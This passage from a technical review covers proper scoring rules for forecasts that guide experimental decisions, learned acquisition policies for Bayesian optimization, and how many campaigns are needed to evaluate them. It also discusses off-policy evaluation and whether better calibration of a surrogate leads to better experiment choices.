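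### Running the other reaction on purpose

The chemist can remove the incentive by leaving part of the decision to chance. She runs the favored reaction with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and divides the forecaster's loss by the probability of the reaction she actually ran. If he is honest, he expects

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33

If he reports 0.05 for A, she favors B, but one time in ten she runs A. A forecast of 0.05 for a reaction that works 60% of the time has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05², or about 0.54. His expected total is

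0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.54 / 0.1) = 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63

The probabilities cancel, so each forecast counts as if the chemist had run both reactions every time. His report still affects which reaction she runs, but he can no longer lower his expected loss by influencing that choice.

The random draw requires her to run the worse experiment, B, some of the time, which lowers her success rate from the 60% she would get by always running A to 55%. It also makes the scores noisy. When she runs B and it works, an honest forecaster loses 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1 in one round, compared with at most 0.40 when she runs A. Only one round in a hundred goes this way, but such rounds account for about a quarter of his expected loss.

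| Chance of running the less favored reaction | Runs that work | Standard deviation of one honest score | Rounds for an average within ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.40 | about 60 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.79 | about 250 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 2.56 | about 2,600 |

The last column uses the approximate 95% interval from the audit of the surrogate. If the chemist ran both reactions in every round, she would need about 27 rounds. If she cut the deliberate poor runs from 10% to 1%, she would wait about ten times as long for an equally precise score. With a thousand candidates and a 10% chance spread evenly over all but the favorite, she would multiply the loss on any other reaction by about 10,000.

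She must also run whichever experiment the draw selects. If it selects B, she will still prefer to run A, and a forecaster who expects her to switch has his old incentive back. She can exclude dangerous reactions if she fixes the list before hearing the forecasts, but then his forecasts about those reactions are never tested.

### Which rules reward an honest forecast?

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) started the theory with decision makers who choose deterministically between actions with two possible outcomes. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can be strictly proper in this setting, because a forecaster loses nothing by misreporting the outcome probabilities of an action that nobody takes. A weaker property, quasi-strict properness, requires a strict incentive for honesty only about the action taken.

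Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended this to any number of outcomes and to random decisions. Write P for the reported probabilities and D_i(P) for the probability that the decision maker then takes action i. In terms of rewards, a rule is proper exactly when its score for outcome o, after action i, has the form

S_i,o(P) = G(P) − G′(P) : P + G′_i,o(P) / D_i(P)

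G is the expected score of an honest forecaster. It is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. G′ is its slope, and the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Only the last term depends on the outcome, and it includes the same division by probability that the chemist used. G′ must be zero for an action that has no chance of being taken.

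If every action has some chance of being chosen, any strictly convex G gives a strictly proper scoring rule. Chen and Kash left open whether some unusual decision rules that exclude certain actions might also allow a strictly proper scoring rule. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) summarizes later work by Chen and colleagues as showing that only completely mixed decision rules, which give every action a chance, preserve properness. It adds that properness is lost when a principal chooses the decision rule that maximizes her own welfare.

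Frongillo and Kash (2012) explain why convexity keeps appearing in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. For a fixed report, the forecaster's expected score is a linear function of the true probabilities. If honesty is always optimal, the expected score from an honest report is the maximum of these linear functions at every point, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. Their theorem covers ordinary scoring rules, auctions with a single bidder and forecasts used for decisions.

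The chemist's original scheme fails this test. For penalties the condition is reversed, so the honest penalty halfway between two situations must be at least the average of their honest penalties. Suppose one reaction works with probability 0.2 and the other never works. The honest penalty is 0.16, and it is still 0.16 if the two reactions swap probabilities. Halfway between these two situations, both reactions work with probability 0.1 and the honest penalty is 0.09, which is below the average of 0.16.

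She can fix the scheme without randomness by giving the forecaster one point whenever the reaction works and subtracting the squared error. An honest forecaster then expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 if she runs A and 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 if she runs B, so he wants her to run A. In general, his expected score is the square of the success probability, so it rises with that probability. Chen and Kash derive this rule from their formula and credit it to Othman and Sandholm. It is quasi-strictly proper, because he can still report anything below 0.6 for B without changing his expected score.

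*Joint Scoring Rules* also cites Othman and Sandholm, but for the result that no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper when the principal always takes the best-looking action. The two statements are compatible because this result covers only symmetric rules, under which a reliable failure earns as much as a reliable success. The extra point breaks that symmetry by giving the forecaster an interest in whether the reaction works.

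### Is an honest adviser a shareholder?

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that some interest of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the principal always follows the recommendation. The expert's pay depends on his report and on the actual outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules make honesty optimal whatever the expert believes.

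A proper rule of this kind can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value to the principal, but not to reveal anything else about the outcome, such as its variance or the probability of a particular accident. If the rule also rewarded him for getting those quantities right, he could gain by recommending actions that made them easy to get right.

Leaving aside edge cases and any private information the principal has, every proper rule can be written as

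score = f(m) · y − g(m)

where m is the expected value he reports and y is the value the principal actually obtains. The function f must never be negative and must never fall as m rises, and it determines g up to a constant. Oesterheld and Conitzer read f(m) as a number of shares in the principal's project and g(m) as their price. If f is always above zero, recommending anything but a best action costs him money.

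In the simplest version with rising prices, f(m) = m and g(m) = m²/2. The price rises as the expert buys more of a share, and he stops when it reaches what he thinks a share is worth. If a success is worth 1 and he recommends A, he buys 0.6 of a share for 0.18 and expects it to pay 0.36, for a profit of 0.18. If he recommends B, he buys 0.1 of a share and expects a profit of only 0.005. The amount he buys reveals his probability, but his expected profit depends on which experiment he recommends. The payoffs are half those of the rule with the extra point.

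Chen and Kash have a similar rule for any number of outcomes, 2Um − U², where U is the reported expected value and m is the value obtained. They call it quasi-strictly proper, meaning that it strictly rewards an accurate report of the full distribution for the chosen action. With more than two outcomes, it can't do this, because the score uses only the expected value, which two different distributions can share. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem rules out any rule with this property in their setting.

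So when the chemist always follows the advice, a rule that strictly rewards an honest recommendation amounts to a share in the result. The relevant result depends on how she defines value. If value is the amount by which the next yield beats her record, the expert should recommend the candidate with the highest expected improvement. If value is the best yield of the whole series, his pay also depends on experiments that other people choose later.

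The random draw avoids giving the forecaster a share in the outcome, so he gains nothing if the reactions go well. He also reveals a full distribution for every candidate. But he only forecasts, and the chemist applies her own rule to his forecasts to make the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer count the full distributions as an advantage of this approach, and object mainly to the randomization and the scaled-up payments.

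### Outside interests and several forecasters

An expert may also care about the decision for reasons other than his pay. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks for the chance of rain from a forecaster who is related to the owner of the banquet hall. Suppose she rents the hall if he puts the chance at 50% or more, and a rental is worth 0.2 to him, in the same units as his squared-error penalty. If he believes the chance is 40%, saying 50% raises his expected penalty by only 0.01, so he says 50%.

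Boutilier chooses the payment so that it and the expert's outside interest together form a proper score. Here the mayor would deduct 0.2 whenever she rents the hall. This works only if she knows how much he stands to gain. If the rental is worth 0.25 to him, he still gains 0.05 after the deduction, and he will exaggerate the chance of rain whenever he believes it is between about 28% and 50%. Boutilier gives general bounds on how far such an expert will misreport and how much the decision maker can lose.

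Using several forecasters creates a further problem, because one of them may profit by misleading the decision maker. In a decision market, traders take turns revising public forecasts, and each is paid for improving the forecast for the action eventually taken. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives two actions success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. A trader who knows that the second probability is really 0.75 earns nothing by reporting it, because the first action still looks better. If she reports 0.81, the decision maker switches to the worse action, and she expects a profit for improving on the forecast of 0.3. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that, in general, no expert should be able to bet against the decision maker's project.

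Competition can also help. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers predictors that share the same knowledge, each rewarded for how much it outscores the others. The decision maker uses the most favorable forecast for each action. If one predictor reports 0.05 for A and a rival honestly reports 0.6, the chemist runs A, and the first predictor's expected squared error is about 0.30 worse than its rival's. If both report 0.05, either can improve its score by honestly reporting 0.6. The paper proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action, without choosing at random. The proof relies on the predictors having the same knowledge, so it doesn't conflict with the result on shares, which covers experts who might each know something the others don't.

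### From paid experts to trained models

The same arithmetic applies to a fitted surrogate, even though payment doesn't influence its forecasts. Suppose an auditor compares two surrogates, scoring each on the reactions that its own forecasts led the chemist to run. One correctly gives A a probability of 0.6. The other had too little data on A's ligand and gives it 0.05, so the chemist runs a different reaction. The second surrogate gets the better (lower) score, 0.09 against 0.24. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the test reactions without regard to either surrogate's forecasts, as with the twenty random ones, or by running some reactions at random and weighting the scores. Evaluators use the same weighting to estimate a policy's value from logged data.

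Training the surrogate by ordinary fitting takes the measured reactions as given and moves each forecast toward the result. This creates no pressure to steer the chemist, although the bad forecast for A stays uncorrected as long as she avoids A. The pressure arises if a developer trains the surrogate on its score in live use, or keeps whichever of several versions scores best there. Either process can favor a surrogate that makes the chemist run predictable reactions, even if nobody intended it.

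Decision scoring rules can also serve as a training signal. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used strictly proper decision scoring rules to train several agents in simulations. Each agent had part of the information and reported probabilities to guide a choice, and the agents learned the task. This supports using the rules beyond human experts, though a simulation can repeat choices far more easily than a laboratory can.

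The theorem about shares explains why developers usually train selection policies on results, as Volpp and colleagues did when they rewarded their network for low regret. A score for accuracy alone would reward a recommender for choosing predictable experiments. The theorem assumes an expert who perfectly maximizes his expected score, and training only approximates that, but the direction of the incentive is the same. Boutilier's problem also applies, and it is harder here. If training has left a model with some interest in which experiment the chemist runs, nobody knows how large that interest is or, therefore, how much to deduct.

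Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an arrangement that resembles a program with a separate predictor and policy. One expert sometimes knows the best action. When he names it, the principal follows his advice and pays him in proportion to the value she obtains. She also pays a second expert by Brier's rule for predicting the outcome of that action. The second expert can safely be paid by an ordinary accuracy score because the action is already chosen and his forecast can't change it. In Bayesian optimization, the surrogate's forecasts can change which experiment is chosen, because the acquisition function uses them to compute its choice.

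## How are learned selection policies judged, and how many runs does that take?

No measurement shows whether a single experiment was the right choice, so researchers judge a selection policy by whole campaigns. A campaign is a series of experiments chosen one after another until the budget runs out. Developers usually train policies this way too, by having a network run many simulated campaigns and rewarding good results.

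### Training on simulated campaigns

Volpp and colleagues replaced the acquisition formula with a neural network called MetaBO. For each candidate, the network receives the surrogate's mean and standard deviation, the candidate's location, the current step number and the total budget, and returns one score. The location lets it learn where good results tend to lie in problems of a certain kind, and the step number lets it explore early and explore less later.

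In training, the program draws a function from a family of simulated problems that are quick to evaluate and runs a campaign on it. It picks each candidate at random, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so that it sometimes tries candidates other than the highest-scoring one. The reward after each step is minus the regret, which the developer can calculate because the optimum of a simulated problem is known or can be approximated on a grid. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of choices that led to higher rewards than expected, and limits how far each update can move the policy. After training, the network stays fixed and the program always takes the candidate with the highest score.

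This reward doesn't penalize an experiment for failing to set a record if later experiments benefit from it. Volpp and colleagues tested this on a family of curves with a broad, low bump at a fixed place and a narrow, tall peak elsewhere, whose position can be worked out from the bump's height. MetaBO learned to run its first experiment on the bump and then go to the peak, even though the first experiment would look like a poor choice if judged by its own result.

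MetaBO's main comparison used three standard test functions with two or three variables (Branin, Goldstein-Price and Hartmann-3), each randomly shifted and rescaled by up to 10%. The baselines were expected improvement and the transfer acquisition function, which adds to expected improvement the gains predicted by surrogates fitted to earlier problems. In median regret over 100 runs on unseen variants, MetaBO clearly beat expected improvement, especially early on, and beat the transfer method over much of the budget. On smooth random functions with no other structure to learn, it did at least about as well as expected improvement.

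A MetaBO policy also had to tune four control settings on real hardware, a pendulum that a motor must hold upright. The policy had trained only on a simulation without friction. In ten campaigns, it consistently found working settings in fewer than ten trials, while the baselines did not reliably do so in 25.

### From few-shot learning to end-to-end policies

*Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (Hsieh, Hsieh and Liu, 2021) introduces FSAF, a network meant to adapt to a new kind of problem using a small amount of related data. It estimates the total future reward from running each candidate. A direct version overfitted, beating expected improvement on the training functions but doing much worse on new ones. Hsieh and colleagues fixed this by training several networks together and drawing them toward the choices of a standard acquisition function.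 FSAF was then the best or among the best on five benchmark functions and five real data sets, judged mostly by median regret over 100 trials. In the same tests, the published MetaBO network did poorly on functions with many local peaks, perhaps because it had trained on smooth ones. The best standard acquisition function also changed from function to function, so a policy's rank depends on the choice of test problems.

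Later systems learn prediction and selection together. NAP (2023) trains a predictor and an acquisition function jointly by reinforcement learning. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026), which uses NAP as a baseline, describes its prediction loss as an auxiliary loss that stabilizes training. *PABBO* (2025), which learns from comparisons between pairs of candidates, also has separate outputs for prediction and selection. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) calls the policy the primary object and the predictive model an auxiliary training signal.

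An auditor can still score such a system's forecasts with log loss, but a good score is weaker evidence about its choices than it would be for MetaBO. MetaBO uses the forecasts as an input when choosing, whereas this system chooses through a separate output of the network. Iwata (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Deep Kernel Acquisition Functions for Bayesian Optimization*, went further and trained the surrogate itself to shrink the gap to the optimum instead of to fit the data, so nothing in that training rewards accurate probabilities.

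A laboratory may have only old records to train on, and those can't supply the result of an experiment nobody ran. *CAP* (Fu, Fu and Ni, 2026) fits a statistical model to the records of 20 earlier campaigns, draws artificial functions from it and trains the policy on those. The paper compares CAP with standard formulas, transfer methods and earlier learned policies. Every method got the same target problems, starting points and number of experiments, which was five per variable (30 for six variables, 100 for twenty). CAP had the best median final value on four of five families of synthetic functions, with 100 target problems in each, and on two engineering simulations, with 20 in each. On the remaining family, the 2021 method FSAF did best.

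### A correct answer that exists only in simulation

In a simulation, the developer can compute the function's value at every candidate and so knows which one is best. Geminiani and Klein (2026), in *IQS-BO*, use that knowledge to train a policy without reinforcement learning. Their network gives each candidate a probability of being the best in the set, and they score those probabilities against the true answer with log loss. For the same reason that log loss is strictly proper for yields, the expected loss is lowest when the network reports the correct probabilities given the data so far and the family of training functions.

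So a proper scoring rule can train a selection policy and grade its choices, but only on the question of which candidate has the highest value. The chemist needs to know which reaction is most useful to run next, given her remaining budget. In her laboratory, even the simpler question of which candidate has the highest value has no known answer.

Geminiani and Klein tested IQS-BO on ten problems with three variables, using 90 random starts each. With the same Gaussian process and candidates, it outperformed six standard acquisition functions, though it sometimes tied with one of them when there was little data. On problems with 20 to 200 variables, two versions of IQS-BO had the best average ranks at the end of the budget.

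They also trained a version to predict each candidate's improvement over the record, another reasonable target, but it lost to the original in about 85% of 900 paired runs. Both networks had exact answers to learn from. Comparing whole campaigns showed which one searched better, which the training losses could not have done.

### What counts as a good campaign?

Final and cumulative regret can rank policies differently, because only cumulative regret rewards fast early progress. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison between a Bayesian optimizer and 50 expert chemists on recorded reaction yields. The chemists' yields were 15% higher after five experiments, but the optimizer was ahead on average by the fifteenth. A laboratory that can run only five reactions would therefore prefer the chemists.

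Automated laboratories (self-driving labs) usually report one of two ratios. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method takes to reach a target, divided by the number the policy takes. If random choice takes 60 reactions to reach a yield of 0.80 and the policy takes 10, the factor is 6. The enhancement factor is the policy's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. If the policy has reached 0.90 after 20 reactions and random choice has reached 0.75, the factor is 1.2.

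Random choice is a convenient reference because its progress is predictable. The chance that n random experiments all give results below y is F(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the fraction of the search space with results below y. The chance of finding nothing in the top 1% therefore falls to one half after about 69 experiments. The enhancement factor cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median one. If the median yield is 0.46 and the best is 0.92, no policy can score above 2, so a low factor may only mean that the search space has few bad regions.

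The two ratios can differ widely for the same project. One project that Adesiji and colleagues review used Bayesian optimization to search for tough 3D-printed structures. It matched the best result of a grid search with 18 times fewer experiments, an acceleration factor of 18, but its enhancement factor was about 1.2. When the target was the optimizer's own best result, the acceleration factor was 56.

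Across the studies in their review, acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Of the 33 factors they list, 19 come from replaying recorded experiments, seven from computer models and only seven from physical campaigns. A replay needs no new experiments, but the policy can choose only experiments that someone has already run, and repeating one always returns the same measurement error. The median may also overstate the typical acceleration, because only about 40% of the 111 studies they found on self-driving labs reported a benchmark, and groups with disappointing results have less reason to publish one. Newer results are in a similar range. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports that after 100 experiments, the expected values from its two best strategies were 1.8 and 2 times those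 found by random choice.

An improvement over random choice is hard to interpret without a second baseline. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes the Robot Scientist, a system that worked out which yeast genes control which steps in making certain amino acids. It chose experiments by minimizing the expected cost of reaching the one correct hypothesis, the quantity EC in the earlier example of the failed reaction. That cost included the price of materials, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. The second baseline always ran the cheapest experiment not yet done, as a University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture explains. The Robot Scientist spent 100 times less than random selection, but only three times less than this second baseline.

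The cheapest-first rule was therefore about 33 times cheaper than random selection, although it ignored the hypotheses. Most of the hundredfold saving came from avoiding expensive materials, so the factor of three is the better measure of how well the system reasoned about hypotheses. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, King recalls that in 2004 the full cycle was not yet automated and the system made no new discoveries. The more recent *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* reports that its method cost 10% as much as random selection in ten repeats on synthetic data.

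### Counting campaigns

Suppose a campaign succeeds if it finds a yield above 0.90 within 100 reactions. The chemist wants to know whether a new policy, which succeeds 60% of the time, is better than her old one, which succeeds 50% of the time. She doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them. The usual approximation for the number of independent campaigns she needs with each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

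The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

| Success rates | Campaigns with each policy | Reactions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 | about 312,000 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 | about 77,000 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 | about 18,000 |
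| 50% and 90% | about 17 | about 3,400 |

A few dozen campaigns can be enough to reveal a policy's large advantage over random choice, but finding out which of two good policies is better takes far more campaigns than a laboratory can run.

Testing predictions takes far fewer reactions than testing policies, because a campaign of 100 reactions yields 100 scored forecasts but only one success or failure. Suppose the chemist compares two surrogates whose average scores differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of the score differences. Relative to the scatter, this gap is about as large as the gap between policy success rates of 50% and 60%. By the same calculation, she needs about 196 reactions to compare the surrogates, if the reactions are independent and representative, and 77,000 to compare the policies. A factor of about four comes from testing both surrogates on the same reactions,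 and the remaining factor of about 100 comes from scoring every reaction instead of every campaign.

She can reduce the number of campaigns needed by recording each one's final yield instead of just success or failure. If final yields vary between campaigns with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the policies' average yields differ by 0.02, about 100 campaigns with each policy are enough, though that still takes 20,000 reactions.

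### Paired runs in simulation

In a simulation, both policies can start from the same data on the same problem. Only the problems where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better, since the rest are either easy for both or too hard for both. Suppose the new policy alone succeeds on 15% of problems and the old one alone on 5%, with the same result for both on the rest. The gap is still ten percentage points, but detecting it now takes about 150 pairs of campaigns, or 300 campaigns instead of 770.

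A simulated campaign takes only computing time, so researchers can run hundreds. Published comparisons still differ widely in their number of runs. The last column below gives the approximate 95% interval around a 50% success rate for each number of runs.

| Comparison | Runs with each policy | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Volpp and colleagues, real pendulum | 10 | ±31 points |
| Fu and colleagues, each engineering simulation | 20 | ±22 points |
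| Hsieh and colleagues, each test function | 100 | ±10 points |
| Geminiani and Klein, ten problems together | 900 | ±3 points |

Geminiani and Klein count wins over 900 paired runs, and their intervals are mostly about three points either way. But the runs cover only ten problems. The narrow intervals mean that the result would probably hold for new random starts on those ten problems, but they don't show that it would hold for other problems.

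Using simulated runs to choose a policy for the laboratory assumes that the policy that does better in simulation will also do better in the laboratory. The simulation only has to rank the policies correctly, not reproduce their success rates, but the ranking can be wrong if real yields have more local peaks or more noise than simulated ones. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed in the most complicated search spaces.

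The evidence on whether learned policies work outside their training conditions is mixed. MetaBO's success on the real pendulum shows that a policy can handle friction that was absent from its training, but Volpp and colleagues had centered the training range on that pendulum's measured lengths and masses. On simulated pendulums with lengths and masses at or below about 50 to 70% of the measured values, MetaBO didn't reach the required regret within 30 trials. IQS-BO did better outside its training range. When trained on functions within a narrow band of smoothness, it performed about as well as standard Bayesian optimization on test functions mostly outside that band, but this test also used computed functions rather than laboratory experiments.

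A short physical trial can rule out a complete failure of transfer. If all ten campaigns on a real device succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 69% to 100%. That excludes a policy that usually fails, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that succeeds 75% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

### Using another policy's records

A laboratory that has run one policy for years might hope to learn from its records how a different policy would have performed. Estimating one policy's value from data that another collected is called off-policy evaluation. The standard estimate gives more weight to recorded campaigns that the new policy would have been likelier to produce:

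V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / b(aₜ | hₜ)

Gᵢ is the result of recorded campaign i, such as its best yield. At step t of that campaign, aₜ is the experiment that was run and hₜ is the data available beforehand. The new policy would have chosen that experiment with probability π, and the old one chose it with probability b. Each step's weight is calculated the same way as when the chemist scored forecasts for two reactions, and the weights are multiplied over all the steps. The estimate is right on average as long as the old policy had some chance of making every choice the new one might make.

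Multiplying across steps makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the old policy chose uniformly among 10 candidates at each of 10 steps, and the new policy always has one definite choice. A recorded campaign matches the new policy's choices at every step with probability (1/10)¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and every other campaign gets a weight of zero. With 1,000 recorded campaigns, the chance of even one match is about one in ten million, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero, however good the new policy is. If a match did occur, its result would be multiplied by ten billion before averaging. The estimate is right on average only because extremely rare, enormous overestimates balance the zeros.

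Greater overlap between the policies helps when campaigns are short. If the old policy makes the new one's choice 90% of the time, 35% of campaigns match over 10 steps, which is plenty, but only about one in 38,000 matches over 100 steps. Many laboratories have records from a policy that always ran the candidate with the highest expected improvement. Because that policy could not have chosen anything else, the method can't use its records to judge a policy that would have chosen differently.

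The chemist could more easily estimate what would happen if the new policy chose only the first experiment and the old one chose the rest. With uniform choice among 10 candidates, about a tenth of the records match the new policy's first choice, so a few hundred campaigns give a usable estimate. That first choice may have a different value when the new policy also chooses the later experiments.

The alternative is to fit a predictive model to the records and run the new policy on the model, which can supply a result for any experiment. Fu and colleagues train CAP this way, though they test it on separate target problems. This approach avoids the weights that explode in long campaigns, but the model's errors now affect the policy's measured results. If the model is too optimistic about an untested ligand, a policy that favors this ligand will look better than it is, and a policy trained on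 the same model may have learned to favor the ligand because of that error. The chemist can check the model's forecasts by running some of those reactions and scoring the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, as with any other forecast.

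## Does a better-scoring predictor lead to better experiments?

Of two imperfect surrogates, the one with the better score can lead to the worse choice of experiment, and every real surrogate is imperfect. A perfect surrogate would avoid this problem. It gives the true distribution for every reaction, so it has the best possible expected score, and the expected improvement computed from it is correct for every candidate. An auditor therefore can't rely on the scores of real surrogates to judge the choices made with them, even though comparing scores takes far fewer reactions. In the earlier calculation, the chemist needed 196 reactions to compare two surrogates and 77,000 to compare two selection policies.

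### Errors that change the score and errors that change the choice

Suppose a well-calibrated surrogate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for a typical reaction, and a bug adds 10 percentage points to every predicted mean. Shifting a normal forecast with standard deviation σ by d raises its expected log loss by d²/(2σ²), which here is 100/50, or 2 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). This is equivalent to giving each measured yield about a seventh of the density it had before. But if the policy ranks candidates by the upper confidence bound, an acquisition function that adds a fixed multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, the bug raises every candidate's value by the same 10 points. The ranking doesn't change, so the chemist runs the same reactions as before.

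The same bug does harm under expected improvement, because that formula compares the forecasts with a measured record. In the earlier example, the record was 0.75, and expected improvement favored candidate A over candidate B by 0.020 to 0.004. With 0.10 added to both means, A's expected improvement is 0.070 and B's is 0.090, so the chemist runs B. The surrogate's log loss doesn't depend on which policy uses the forecasts, so it can't show whether the bug changes the choice of experiment.

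An error can also barely change the average score and still lead the chemist to choose the wrong experiment. Suppose she has 1,000 candidates and the surrogate is right about 999 of them. The exception is the best reaction, which yields 92% on average but has a predicted mean of 82%. This mistake worsens the average score over all the candidates by 0.002 nats, and a random test set of twenty reactions has a 2% chance of including that reaction. If the runner-up has a predicted mean of 88%, the chemist runs that instead. This surrogate scores almost 2 nats better than the one with the bug but may never lead her to the best reaction.

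*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with real materials data. The task was to find the best of 608 porous crystals for separating xenon from krypton. A quick calculation ranked the crystals almost exactly as a slower simulation did, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But only two of the 608 came within 1% of the best, and the quick calculation's ranking was unreliable at the top. Simulating only the crystals it ranked highest left a regret of 4.52, while the best learned surrogate reached 0.41.

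### Calibration and regret in 4,000 runs

These examples show that the link can fail, but not how often it does. Foldager and colleagues tested it on standard optimization problems, using calibration as their measure of prediction quality. They compared four kinds of surrogate:

- Gaussian processes
- random forests, which average many decision trees
- deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained neural networks
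- Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight

Each kind had 1,000 runs, with ten problems in each number of dimensions from one to ten and ten random starts per problem. Every run began with ten random points and added 90 chosen by expected improvement. Foldager and colleagues measured calibration error as the squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency observed on 1,000 random test points, averaged over 20 probability levels. The calibration errors below are for surrogates trained on 100 random points.

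| Surrogate | Average final regret | Calibration error | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0022 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.0316 | 0.005 | −0.04 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.5614 | 0.089 | −0.23 |
| All four together | | | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.28 means that calibration error accounts for about 8% of the variation in regret, and that comes mostly from differences between the kinds of model. The Bayesian neural network was badly calibrated and searched worse than random choice, which had a regret of 0.30. Including it creates an overall trend that is absent within the other three kinds of model and reversed within the Bayesian neural network's own results, an example of Simpson's paradox. When Foldager and colleagues instead measured the calibration of surrogates trained on the points the search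 had chosen, the overall correlation fell to 0.16.

A very high calibration error is a warning, mainly because it suggests an unsuitable kind of model. But calibration error is almost no help in predicting which of two Gaussian processes will search better. One reason may be that the Gaussian processes usually ended very close to the optimum, which left little variation in regret to explain.

Foldager and colleagues also changed the calibration by multiplying every standard deviation by a constant between 0.01 and 100 throughout the search. All four surrogates were best calibrated with a constant above 1, so all had been somewhat overconfident. But the Gaussian process and the deep ensemble searched best with their standard deviations unchanged. Small changes had little effect on regret, but regret rose steeply once the calibration error passed about 0.08. Among surrogates with the same calibration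 error, the overconfident ones tended to have lower regret than the underconfident ones, probably because expected improvement becomes more like random choice as the standard deviations grow.

Calibration is only one part of a proper score. Like the forecaster who always said 50%, a surrogate that gives every reaction the same distribution can be perfectly calibrated, but it gives the policy no basis for choosing between them. Log loss and CRPS also depend on resolution, so they might correlate with regret more strongly than calibration error does, but the study didn't test this.

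### Recalibrating during the search

Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*. In each round of the search, their method corrects the surrogate's standard deviations without requiring new experiments. It leaves out one measured point, refits the surrogate to the rest, and records where the left-out value falls in the forecast distribution. It repeats this for every point, then widens or narrows the standard deviations until, for example, an 80% interval contains about 80% of the left-out values.

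Their clearest example is a curve in one variable, the Forrester function. The search starts from three points that all miss the region containing the minimum. An ordinary Gaussian process is too sure of its forecasts there, never explores the region and gets stuck in a shallower dip. With the correction, the standard deviations widen and the search soon finds the true minimum. In five repeats, the average lowest value was −4.98 with the correction and −0.99 without it. (A different fix, transforming the measured values before fitting, reached −6.02.)

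The correction also helped on several other test functions. On seven further tasks with five runs each, the corrected search beat the uncorrected search in 23 of 35 runs, which would happen about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. It did worse on one of those tasks, a function with many sharp edges. When tuning image classifiers, it found better settings in about half as many steps on one data set and gave no improvement on another.

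In a 4,000-run study, Foldager and colleagues applied the same kind of correction and found no general benefit. The correction lowered the calibration error of all four surrogates, but regret stayed about the same or rose slightly. The random forest's calibration error fell from 0.039 to 0.014, while its regret rose from 0.032 to 0.040.

Foldager and colleagues later published a larger version of the study with three acquisition functions, 128 test problems and six real tuning tasks. On the tuning tasks, the correction raised the Gaussian process's regret from 0.0034 to 0.0060 and the deep ensemble's from 0.0013 to 0.0019. It also made both surrogates slightly worse calibrated, so the higher regret is stronger evidence against the correction method than against calibration itself. Before correction, the deep ensemble had the lowest regret on these tasks, although its calibration error was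 about two and a half times the Gaussian process's.

The results may conflict because the searches started with different amounts of data. Deshpande and Kuleshov mostly began with three to five points, and Foldager and colleagues always began with ten. On the Forrester function, the corrected search won four of five runs when it started from three points but only two of five when it started from ten. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. The amount of starting data also can't be the whole explanation, because ten points cover a one-variable curve well but leave most of a ten-variable space empty.

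A few test points also can't reliably show whether a surrogate needs correcting. Foldager and colleagues prove that, for a perfect surrogate and N independent test points, the observed frequency at probability level p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). With ten points and p = 0.5, that is 16 percentage points. So even if every forecast were right, seven of ten yields could easily fall below their predicted medians, and a correction based on those ten points would make the forecasts worse.

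Deshpande and Kuleshov also support calibration with a proof that a calibrated surrogate gives the right expected value, averaged over the candidates, for quantities such as the gain from an experiment. But the surrogate that gives every reaction the same distribution is also calibrated. The chemist needs to know how candidates differ, and a correct average doesn't ensure that any comparison between them is correct.

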